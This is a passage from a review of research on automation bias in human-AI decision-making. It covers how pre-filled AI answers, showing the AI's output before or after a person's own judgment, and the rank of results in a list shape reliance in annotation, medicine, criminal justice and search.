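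It is unclear how far these results apply to real courts and lenders. The participants were laypeople who estimated risks but made no decisions, and nobody asked them to justify their answers. They could change a pre-filled answer with one click. The experiment also used only one model per setting, so it can't show what effect pre-filling would have with a much better or worse model.

### Correcting a parser's output

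People who label data for research have used pre-filled answers for decades. In 1993, the Penn Treebank team, which built a large collection of grammatically labelled English sentences, compared labelling words from scratch with correcting labels that software had assigned. They concluded that correcting was faster, more consistent and more accurate, and many later projects copied the method.

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested whether people who correct the output of a parser, software that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, drift towards its answers. For each word in a sentence, annotators recorded its part of speech, the other word it depends on and the relation between the two. In "you need help", for example, a parser might label "help" as a verb when it is a noun and the object of "need".

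The study used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English and five student annotators with months of training and practice. For each sentence, one annotator wrote an analysis from scratch and a second reviewed it. A third reviewed the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth reviewed the output of the RBG parser. The reviewers didn't know whether they were correcting a person's work or a machine's. This produced three finished analyses of every sentence, and the researchers checked how often each parser's original output agreed with each analysis on both the dependency and the relation.

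| Finished version | Agreement with Turbo's output | Agreement with RBG's output |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person, then reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, then reviewed | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, then reviewed | 84.4% | 87.9% |

People working independently of the Turbo parser disagreed with it on almost 18% of words, but people who reviewed its output changed only about 11%. Reviewers of the RBG parser's output made similarly few changes. Each parser also agreed more with the version made by reviewing the other parser's output than with the version people produced independently, presumably because the two parsers make some of the same mistakes and reviewers left those in place.

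The form was meant to discourage careless acceptance. Every line ended with a marker that the reviewer had to delete to approve the parser's analysis, so keeping an answer took an action too. Reviewers still favoured the parsers' answers, which suggests that they were not only trying to save keystrokes. Correcting an answer probably took more thought than approving it, because the reviewer had to work out a better one.

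The fifth annotator then ranked the versions wherever they differed, without knowing their origin. For the dependencies, this judge preferred the human version to the one based on Turbo in 64% of disagreements, and to the one based on RBG in 61%. The parser answers that reviewers had kept were therefore worse on average, but not always. When a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave, the judge preferred the human alternative in 74% to 85% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. When both parsers gave the same answer, the judge preferred the human alternative in only 52% to 58% of cases.

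This experiment has an unusual control because the comparison group also reviewed a pre-filled analysis, and only its source differed. That rules out a general reluctance to change existing answers as the explanation. But two people worked on the human version and only one on each parser version, so part of the difference in quality could come from the additional work. The experiment also did not test how reviewers would treat a parser's answer printed beside a blank form.

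### Labels suggested by language models

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared conditions much closer to Default and RA Prediction. Online workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, and chose which of 20 labels, such as "family and friends" and "basing decisions on data", applied to each. One group had no help. Two groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, a 2023 language model, in a line of text under the excerpt, and only one of these groups learned that the suggestions came from AI. A fourth group saw the suggested labels highlighted among the answer options.

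The main measure was the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that people also chose. When workers had no help, 40% of these labels were chosen by at least three of five workers, and 8% by all five. When workers saw the suggestions, those shares rose to 81–87% and 28–38% respectively, with the highlighted version producing the 38%.

The rise in full agreement from 8% to 38% combines the effect of pre-filling with the effect of seeing a suggestion at all, because Schroeder and colleagues compared the highlighted labels with no suggestions. Showing the labels as plain text raised full agreement to at least 28%, so highlighting added at most ten percentage points. A small change in each person's behaviour could produce that difference. If five workers each accept a suggestion independently with a probability of 78%, all five accept it 29% of the time. If the probability is 82%, all five accept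 it 37% of the time.

It is also unclear whether the highlighted labels were a default in the full sense. The paper calls them both "pre-filled" and "pre-highlighted", and if workers still had to tick a highlighted box, doing nothing would have left the answer blank. One sign that highlighting saved effort is that workers spent an average of 66 seconds on each excerpt with highlighted labels, compared with 78 when the same labels were shown as text. The group without suggestions averaged 54 seconds but had one fewer question to answer.

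Suggestions can change a study's findings considerably. In this experiment, majorities of people working without suggestions applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four of the 200 excerpts, while majorities of those who saw the text suggestions applied it to 19. A researcher using the second set of labels would conclude that data mattered to many more people's decisions about vaccines. The suggestions also made GPT-4 look far more accurate. On a common measure that runs from 0 to 1, it scored 0.47 when the researchers graded it against unaided answers and 0.79 when they used answers from people who had seen its suggestions. Because reasonable people can disagree about these labels, the experiment can't show how many errors remained in the final labels.

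Agreement between workers is a common test of whether labels are reliable, but suggestions undermine it because workers who copy the same suggestion will agree whether or not it is right. In the Penn Treebank experiment, annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech labels when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected labels assigned by software.

Researchers can count the errors that people leave uncorrected only if they know the right answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables in company reports. Each screen gave a value "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had in fact written every suggestion themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models make. The analysis covered seven tables per person, four of which came with a wrong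 suggestion.

Workers caught 82% of misspelled figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. If the kinds of error were equally common, workers missed about a third of the planted errors. They also rejected some correct suggestions. In a BlackBerry table, the suggested value was right for a technical reason, but only 21% of workers accepted it.

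Half of the workers had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This made them reject fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% for the other workers. A second analysis that adjusted for the workers' characteristics found no difference in accuracy. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect on performance, and neither did making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong.

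Workers with a more negative view of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors. Beck and colleagues treat this as one of their main findings, but it probably depends on how many suggestions were wrong. Four of every seven suggestions contained errors, so suspicion helped. If only one in 50 were wrong, suspicious workers would have few errors to catch and many correct figures they could change by mistake.

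Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group that read the tables without suggestions. This matters most for the errors about rules, which 69% of workers let through. A worker who didn't understand the rules might well have written down the same wrong figure without a suggestion, in which case the suggestion did no harm.

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) included a comparison without AI help, and its results show how much that comparison affects the conclusions. The researchers asked 95 people, about half trained tutors and half members of the public, whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Each person judged 20 examples without help, 20 with a GPT-4 label beside the text, and further sets with explanations. The researchers chose the examples so that the label was wrong for four in every 20. The table shows the results for the label without an explanation,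 and its middle row is calculated from the paper's averages.

| | Tutors, no label | Tutors, with label | Public, no label | Public, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers where the AI was wrong | 52% | 66% | 54% | 76% |
| Right answers where the AI was right | 75% | 79% | 78% | 87% |
| Right answers overall | 70% | 70% | 71% | 74% |

When the AI was wrong, tutors gave the same wrong answer in 66% of cases if they had seen its label and 52% if they had not. The 66% figure alone overstates their over-reliance, because the examples that misled the AI also misled people. Seeing the label added 14 percentage points among tutors and 22 among the public.

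The table also shows why a label can often mislead people without lowering their average accuracy. Among the public, the label added about 0.9 wrong answers over the four examples where the AI was wrong, and about 1.4 right answers over the 16 where it was right. The tutors' gains and losses were smaller and almost cancelled out. Both groups would have scored higher, at 80%, if they had accepted every label.

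Chen and colleagues showed the label without pre-selecting it, so these figures measure the effect of seeing an output. They also made sure the AI was right on the first five examples in every set, to keep participants from losing confidence in it early. This may have made participants more willing to follow it later.

### Drafted messages, notes and reports

People can keep part of a draft, unlike a label, which they either keep or change. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024) gives examples from doctors who answered patients' messages using AI drafts. One doctor sent the first paragraph of a draft unchanged and added details about the patient to the second. Another cut a 103-word draft about knee and elbow pain to 59 words but kept its opening words. A match rate would count both replies as overrides, although the drafts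 clearly shaped them.

Researchers can measure how closely the final text resembles the draft, but two texts on the same subject will resemble each other to some extent anyway. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write about a short story, with an AI suggestion beside the text editor for some tasks and not for others. They compared every response with the suggestion, including responses from people who had never seen it, which served as a baseline. People who saw a complete AI answer wrote texts that were closer to it in wording and sentiment.

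The editor started empty, so this is evidence about seeing a draft, not about starting from one. The suggestions contained no deliberate errors. Participants got a full answer when they had to analyse the story but only an outline when they had to write something creative, so any difference in how much they borrowed could come from the type of suggestion or the type of task.

Drafts have spread quickly in medicine, but clinicians don't seem to accept them passively. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of language models that draft replies to patients. Reviewers often rated the drafts as equal to or better than clinicians' own replies. In trials with real patients, however, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians'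 own replies. Many clinicians felt that drafts reduced their workload, but measurements of the time saved were inconsistent.

Clinicians' low use of these drafts suggests that the drafts were often weak defaults or not defaults at all. If a clinician has to choose to start from a draft, the blank reply is the default. The results might be quite different if every reply opened with the draft already in the text box. Frequent editing doesn't prove careful checking, since a doctor can shorten a message and change its tone without noticing that it gives the wrong advice about a drug.

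*For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into medical records, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures appear to be the share of notes with at least one such error. If so, review corrected most of the faulty notes but left about one note in 13 with an error that could affect the patient's care.

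The same review reports that serious errors also persisted in simulated consultations, and that omissions may be especially hard to find. A clinician can compare a wrong dose in the draft with what she remembers, but if the draft leaves out an allergy, nothing on the page reminds her of it. An empty form doesn't hide omissions in this way, though a clinician who writes the note herself can also forget the allergy. Checking drafts also takes time, and clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each one.

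Radiology reports are a natural place to try the same idea because much of their text is routine. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), a pilot study, compared 30 reports based on simulated AI drafts with 29 based on a normal template. The researchers deliberately put errors into some of the drafts. Median reporting time was 24% lower with the drafts, and the researchers concluded that the accuracy of the finished reports remained stable.

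That conclusion is encouraging, but a study of this size could only have detected a very large change in accuracy. Even if three of the 29 template reports and nine of the 30 draft reports had contained a serious error, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold. The paper calls for a large trial with more readers and with drafts from a real AI system.

The comparison group also started from existing text, a normal template. This presumably describes a healthy scan, and the radiologist changes whatever doesn't fit the patient. If she overlooks a fracture, the template's statement that the bones are intact stays in the report, much as an error in an AI draft would. The pilot therefore compares a draft written for the patient with a generic one, and doesn't show whether either leads to more errors than dictating the report from scratch.

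## Showing the output before or after the user's own judgment

Templates and drafts show a radiologist an answer before she has formed her own view of the scan. Software can instead show its output only after she has given her view. The output and its wording can be identical in both versions, and she makes the final decision either way.

In an output-first sequence, a court officer opens a defendant's file and sees the model's 40% beside it. She reads the file with that number in mind and submits one answer. In a judgment-first sequence, she reads the file and records a provisional judgment, say 20%. The software then shows her the model's 40%, and she keeps or changes her answer. Green and Chen used the judgment-first sequence in their Update condition, where participants scored highest.

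The officer treats whichever answer comes first as the default and needs a reason to change it. If she sees the model's 40% first, she may keep it unless something in the file seems inconsistent with it. She will then accept some wrong outputs that she would have avoided on her own. If she has already recorded 20%, accepting the model's number means admitting that she was wrong, so she will reject some outputs that would have improved her answer. Showing the output first should therefore cause more over-reliance, and showing it after her own judgment should cause more under-reliance.

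Research on advice in general supports the prediction about judgment-first sequences. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) note that when people record an estimate before receiving advice, the average influence of the advice is commonly 0.2 to 0.3, although it should be 0.5 or more if the adviser is at least as good as they are. People do seem able to combine estimates, since *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, cites evidence that they do it accurately when their own opinion is not one of the estimates.

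The prediction about showing the output first is less certain. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies in which people who saw advice before forming an opinion gave fewer estimates close to it than people who judged first. Those who saw the advice first adjusted away from it, which is hard to explain by anchoring alone. According to *Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of this research, people who judged first were also more accurate and less influenced by bad advice. Both groups did better than people with no advice.

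### When more acceptance improves accuracy

Suppose an officer predicts, yes or no, whether each of 100 defendants will miss court. The model predicts 85 correctly, and the officer, unaided, predicts 75 correctly. They disagree on 30 defendants, and the model is right on 20 of those and the officer on 10.

If she judges first and gives way in 20% of disagreements, she gains four right answers and loses two, so she gets 77 right. If she sees the output first and accepts it in 60% of the same cases, she gains 12 and loses six, so she gets 81 right. When acceptance rises equally for right and wrong outputs, the effect on accuracy is:

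change in accuracy = rise in acceptance × (model's accuracy − user's accuracy)

Here the officer's rate of accepting the model's prediction when they disagree rises by 40 percentage points. Because the model is 10 points more accurate than she is, her accuracy rises by four points. If the model were 10 points less accurate than she is, the same rise in acceptance would lower her accuracy by four points.

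Asking for the officer's judgment first can still produce better results with the better model if it helps her choose which outputs to accept. If she accepts half of the 20 outputs that would fix her mistakes and only one of the 10 that would introduce a mistake, she gets 84 right.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts these outcomes by whether people change a provisional judgment that differs from the output. If an officer sees the output first, there is no provisional judgment, so the organisation can't tell from its records which of the officer's mistakes came from the model.

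### Veterinary radiologists

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) report the most direct test with professionals in *Who Goes First?*. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and mark which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI model scored every finding, and the screen flagged those scored at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags from the start. The other eight had to record provisional diagnoses for the whole image before they could reveal them. In both groups the form started with every finding marked absent, so the experiment varied the order without pre-filling the AI's answers.

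The final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings in the output-first group and 89% in the judgment-first group (p = 0.04). But the match rate is a poor measure because most dogs have few of the 33 findings. The AI flagged 11% of findings, so a radiologist who left everything at "absent" would also have matched it on 89% and would have been correct on 93%, more than either group.

Radiologists who saw the flags first marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, while those who judged first marked 65% (p = 0.07). Fogliato and colleagues also compared findings just below and just above the 60% threshold for a flag. Among radiologists who saw the flags first, the share marked present rose from 20% below the threshold to 48% above it. Among those who judged first, it rose from 25% to 40%.

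The difference between the groups came mainly from findings that did not need urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, the output-first group marked it as present 76% of the time, compared with 65% for the judgment-first group. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Perhaps the radiologists examined the X-ray more carefully when a mistake could endanger the animal, but the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results.

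Radiologists in the judgment-first group changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, and switched to the AI's answer in only about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with it. Most of the changes added a finding that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had not marked. Based on the published percentages, radiologists accepted roughly 10% of such flags, but withdrew only about 2% of the findings they had marked and the AI had not flagged. Radiologists may find it easier to admit they overlooked something than to decide that something they saw isn't there.

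Greater agreement with the AI did little to improve accuracy. The AI alone was correct on 94% of findings, the output-first group on 91% and the judgment-first group on 90%. On the findings where radiologists usually agree with each other, the output-first group was more accurate than the judgment-first group when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). These differences are in the expected directions but small compared with their margins of error.

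The judgment-first group also seemed less interested in disagreements with the AI. When radiologists marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the AI's output first said they would ask a colleague in 11% of cases, while those who had judged first said so in 6%. The AI-first group also rated the AI as useful for 36% of images, compared with 17% in the judgment-first group, although with so few participants this difference could be chance. The experiment was also artificial in that the radiologists had one image per dog and no medical history, and knew that their answers would not affect treatment.

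### Deciding first, waiting or asking

Making a judgment before seeing the output might reduce over-reliance because people commit to an answer, or simply because they have to think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested judging first alongside two other ways of making people think. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the questions it did not identify the main source of carbohydrates.

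Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds while the screen said the AI was processing the image, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers call these last three designs cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt a quick decision and prompt people to think.

The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to remove. The figures for correct suggestions are approximate because they are calculated from the other averages.

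| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Decide first, wait or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI where it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answers where the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but participants still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people with no AI. The designs also didn't improve accuracy over all questions. The calculation suggests this is because participants caught more errors but probably also rejected more good suggestions, which were three times as common as errors.

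Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three forcing designs, so waiting half a minute may work about as well as recording an answer. But they compared the designs using fewer people than they used for the main result, so they could have missed a real difference.

People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from the forcing designs. When the AI was wrong, the share of these participants who chose both ingredients correctly rose from 2% to 11% with these designs. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. A design that depends on extra effort may therefore be least helpful to the people most inclined to accept an output without checking it.

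### Wrong outputs before and after a judgment

A provisional judgment is useful only if the person keeps it after seeing a wrong output. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). Participants read witness statements about criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. They also saw an invented AI assessment of "high" or "low" probability of guilt, which they could confirm or modify. The researchers copied this format from RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending, where officials reportedly disagree with the software only 3.2% of the time.

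In the first experiment, 150 people each judged three cases, and the AI's assessment of the last one was wrong, contradicting the witness statements. Half of the participants saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment on a separate screen. The other half gave their own judgment before seeing the assessment. In the last case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the assessment were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. The wrong assessment therefore affected people's own judgments even when it was no longer on the screen.

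Judging first did little to prevent errors once participants saw the AI's wrong output. When they had to confirm or modify that output, 43.2% of the judgment-first group and 34.2% of the output-first group gave the right answer, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 74 people in the judgment-first group, 49 had been right on their own, but only 32 were right after seeing the output.

Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's answer, ten of them in the judgment-first group. Since the form offered only "high", "medium" and "low", the other 67 wrong answers must have been "medium". These participants apparently treated the conflict between the witnesses and the AI as a reason for doubt. Measuring only how often answers matched the AI's would have missed this effect. Their doubt seems reasonable for someone with no reason to think the AI unreliable, but the researchers counted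 "medium" as an error.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three of them. Participants rated guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, those who had already seen the AI's assessment gave an average rating of 28.2, against 18.1 for those who hadn't. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 70.8 for those who had seen the assessment and 79.8 for those who hadn't. Seeing a wrong assessment first shifted ratings about 10 points toward the AI's error.

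The order again made little difference to the answers people gave with the AI's assessment in front of them. In the judgment-first group, 31.3% were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% in the output-first group. The samples are too small to rule out a benefit of ten percentage points from judging first. The experiments do show that people often abandon a correct provisional judgment after seeing a wrong output. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a different person or a committee should examine any disagreement between the user and the AI, which requires recording the user's judgment before they see the output.

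### Reading orders in medical imaging

*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls an AI system a concurrent reader if radiologists see its results while interpreting the scan, and a second reader if they see them only after reading the scan unaided. The guide reports that several studies found concurrent reading faster, with minimally worse performance, though there are few comparisons and their results vary.

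Software used as a second reader should be most useful for catching oversights, because a radiologist who never noticed a small nodule has no decision about it to defend when the software marks it. But she has to examine every mark, including the false ones, which adds time after she has finished reading the scan.

A meta-analysis, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled studies of software that finds nodules on lung CT scans. Reading time rose by an average of 78 seconds per case when the software acted as a second reader, showing its marks after the radiologist's unaided reading. It fell by an average of 11 seconds when the software acted as a concurrent reader, showing its marks from the start. Neither change was statistically significant, so the results are weak evidence that concurrent reading saves time. The paper also argues that reading unaided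 first preserves radiologists' skills, because they continue to practise diagnosis without marks they cannot "unsee".

Many studies compare only concurrent reading, where the output is shown from the start, with unaided reading. They can show how people respond to that output, but not whether judging first would be better. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers scored 68.9% unaided and 90.0% with concurrent AI at distinguishing abnormal images from normal ones, where random guessing scores 50%. They followed the AI in 70% of cases when it missed an abnormality and in 76% when it raised a false alarm. The paper also reports that they rejected 30% of false alarms, so at least one of the two false-alarm figures is wrong.

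Readers followed most of the AI's mistakes and still improved greatly because the AI was wrong in only 12% of cases. If they had first read each case without the AI, they might have copied fewer of its mistakes, but they might also have resisted the outputs that helped them.

Less experienced readers seem to benefit more from AI assistance, but it may also mislead them more. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how well readers detected aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers found 69% of aneurysms without AI and all of them with it. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though the drop was not statistically significant. The most experienced readers found 94% of aneurysms without AI and 97% with it. Experience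 also affected scoring in *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*. Residents tended to rate cancer as more likely when they had AI assistance, but the assistance did not significantly affect the overall category they assigned.

### AI summaries before or after customer reviews

Designers can also choose whether people see an AI output before or after the evidence it draws on. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied this order in a preregistered experiment. They asked 278 people to imagine buying four Amazon products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. After reading each product's description, half saw an AI summary of customer reviews and then four actual reviews, while the other half saw the reviews first. At each stage, all participants rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were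 to buy it, on five-point scales.

The researchers reversed the judgments in real summaries to make positive and negative versions, changing "easy to use" to "difficult to use", for example. They combined these summaries with positive or negative reviews and measured how far each source moved people's ratings in its own direction.

AI summaries had much more influence when they came before the reviews than after. In the fitted model, they moved attitudes by about 0.9 points when they came first and 0.4 points when they came second. The difference was largest for negative summaries, which moved attitudes by about 1.5 points when they came first. Positive ones moved them by only about 0.3 points, perhaps because the product descriptions had already given people a good impression.

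The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second, although this result comes from an exploratory analysis. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people left their attitude unchanged after 46% of the summaries but only 23% of the sets of reviews. Wang and colleagues interpret the results as anchoring on whichever source came first, but that should have made the reviews more influential when they came first than when they came second.

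A simpler explanation is that a summary adds little once people have read the reviews it summarises, while reviews read after a summary still provide new details. If so, participants may have had good reason to give the late summary less weight. However, they were not fully aware of the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%.

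This experiment provides only limited evidence about accepting predictions. There was no right answer, so it can't show whether people relied on the summaries too much or too little. Everyone also rated the product before seeing any summary, so no group saw the AI output without first recording an opinion. The comparison is closer to showing a court officer the model's 40% before or after she reads the file. It suggests the output will have more influence if she hasn't yet seen the evidence, but a defendant's file is harder to interpret than four uniformly negative camera reviews.

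### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because their models differed in accuracy. In the meal experiment, the forcing designs raised people's accuracy by about 19 percentage points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five where the AI was right. If these effects stayed the same, the forcing designs would not change overall accuracy with an AI that was right 79% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right 75% of the time, and overall scores were almost equal with and without forcing.

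Judging first raised the radiologists' accuracy by four points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right, so the break-even point is an AI accuracy of about 67%. Their AI was far more accurate than that, and the group that saw its output first did slightly better overall. These break-even points are rough, because the differences are uncertain and people would probably respond differently to a model that made more mistakes. But they do explain why judging first can do better on the AI's errors in one experiment while seeing the output first does slightly better overall in another.

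The bail and loan experiment is an exception to this pattern because participants scored higher when they judged first, even though the models outperformed them. Green and Chen suggest that judging first helped by training participants. If so, radiologists with a median of nine years' experience probably had less to gain from such training over 40 X-rays.

Expertise could also affect how willing people are to revise their answers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 participants were right 55% of the time before seeing the AI's advice and 73% afterwards. Recording an answer first evidently doesn't stop people who are weak at a task from changing their minds. Participants improved more when the AI's stated confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, which gave them a way to decide when to accept its advice.

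Confidence seems to matter within a task as well. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 participants who had answered first. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. Someone with a 50% chance of adopting it at one level of confidence would have a 37% chance one point higher and a 25% chance two points higher. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so confident people resisted the AI more even when their answers were no better.

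The evidence on time is similarly mixed. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups, although the researchers had expected judging first to take longer. This was partly because those who judged first often spent little time on the AI's results. Thinking for longer may not make people better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong, but also more likely to reject the AI when it was right. This is only an association, and people may take longer over cases where they already doubt the AI.

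A recent medical trial found only a small difference in accuracy between the two orders. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning, Chen and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose cases with an AI system that gave its opinion before or after theirs. In both versions, the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two opinions that noted where they disagreed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. The trial did not isolate the effect of the synthesis, which might have made disagreements harder to ignore in either order.

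The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it appeared. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports a later check of 58 cases, in which the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second, but only 3% when it went first. The researchers had told it to reason independently, but it seems to have anchored on the clinician's answer. A clinician could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. To prevent this, the software could produce its diagnosis before it receives the clinician's, and hide that diagnosis until she has recorded her own.

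## The position of an output in a list

Some software shows several model outputs at once, such as five possible diagnoses ranked from most to least likely. The top diagnosis is the easiest to choose, because a doctor reads it first and can stop there if it seems to fit the patient. It isn't strictly a default, since the software doesn't select any of the diagnoses in advance.

A doctor might choose the first diagnosis in a list because she never read the others, or because she took its rank as a sign of quality. It might also be the best diagnosis, in which case she would have chosen it anywhere in the list.

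Researchers can separate the effect of position from that of quality only by swapping the order, as in the design described earlier. Suppose 70% of doctors choose pneumonia when it is listed first and 20% choose heart failure when it is listed second. Another group then sees the same patient with the two diagnoses swapped. Pneumonia would still get 70% if only quality mattered, but 20% if only position mattered. If it gets 50%, moving down one place has lowered its share by 20 percentage points. That drop combines the effects of doctors' trust in the ranking and the advantage of being read first.

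### Search results in a different order

The best-known experiments of this kind used search engines. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked students' eye movements as they used Google to answer ten questions. With normal results, students looked at the top two summaries about equally often but clicked on the top one far more. For 43% of clicks on the top result, the eye tracker had not recorded a look at the second.

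In the next phase, the researchers secretly changed the order of the search results. One group saw Google's normal ranking, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page reversed. None of the students suspected anything. Separate judges compared how promising the summaries looked. The table combines the normal and swapped groups and counts pages where a student clicked one of the top two results but not both.

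| Judges' opinion | Clicked only the top result | Clicked only the second result |
|---|---|---|
| Top result better | 34 | 2 |
| Equally good | 20 | 4 |
| Second result better | 15 | 9 |

The better result got 94% of these clicks when it was at the top and 38% when it was second. A few students produced all these clicks, so the percentages are rough, but the gap would be hard to explain if position had no effect.

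Students who saw the reversed page adapted somewhat by reading more summaries and clicking further down, at an average rank of 4.0 instead of 2.7. But even among clicks on the first five positions, the reversed group's choices were less relevant.

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reported similar results with the same three orderings. Students favoured higher links even when the summaries were less relevant, and they examined the worse rankings more closely but were still less successful. The two papers share several authors, so this is probably not a fully independent confirmation.

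Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008) ran a more independent test in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* They gave 30 science students in Dublin a simulated Google and reversed the order of half the result lists. The table shows how often students' first click was on the result that Google had ranked first or tenth.

| Google's ranking | At the top of the list | At the bottom of the list |
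|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 10% |
| Tenth | 41% | 2% |

Students chose the tenth-ranked result at the top about four times as often as the first-ranked result at the bottom. Quality still mattered, since they chose the first-ranked result much more often than the tenth-ranked one when each was in the same position. Another group of students, who saw the results in random order, largely agreed with Google's ranking, so the reversed lists did put the worst results first. But reversing a list also changes what surrounds each item. The best result at the bottom had nine others above it, any of which might have seemed good enough.

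People may have become less dependent on position since then. In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated Pan and colleagues' design in 2016 with 25 German students. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks in its normal place, 55% when it was second and 50% when it was last. Students spent 38 seconds on a page with the results in reverse order, compared with 17 on a normal one. Schultheiß and colleagues conclude that relevance affected clicks more than position did.

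The participants mostly studied library science or related subjects, which may have made them unusually careful searchers. They also rated the results' relevance after finishing each search, when they already knew which pages had been useful. This would make relevance look more important to their choices than it was when they clicked. A fall from 80% to 55% after moving down one place still suggests a considerable position effect, though each group had only about eight people.

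### Trusting the ranking or stopping early

Joachims and colleagues attribute the preference for the top result to trust in Google, because students often looked at the second result but did not choose it. Keane and colleagues think it more likely that people stop at the first result that seems good enough. They cite an experiment in which people favoured the top items even when the results appeared as plain text lists.

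A randomly ordered list is a cleaner test of the effect of position, because its order contains no information about quality. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) uses data from Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose from 48 songs. People favoured early positions even when the order was random, and did so more strongly than the AI agents in the paper. This is probably because few people want to explore all 48 songs.

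People's ratings of search results also cast doubt on trust as the main explanation. In three experiments with Covid-19 searches, *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) found no relationship between the rank of accurate information and how much people trusted it. People distrusted misinformation even when it ranked highly. Someone asked to rate a result has to look at it, which removes much of the advantage of being read first. However, a page can be trustworthy without answering the question, so people may still use rank to judge relevance.

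*An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (2007) provides evidence for both explanations. When the right result was low on the page, people searched for longer and succeeded less often, partly because they rarely looked that far down. People looking for a fact also tried top results that seemed less relevant to them, which suggests that they trusted the ranking more than their own judgment. Success fell less when people wanted a particular website, because the right result was more obvious.

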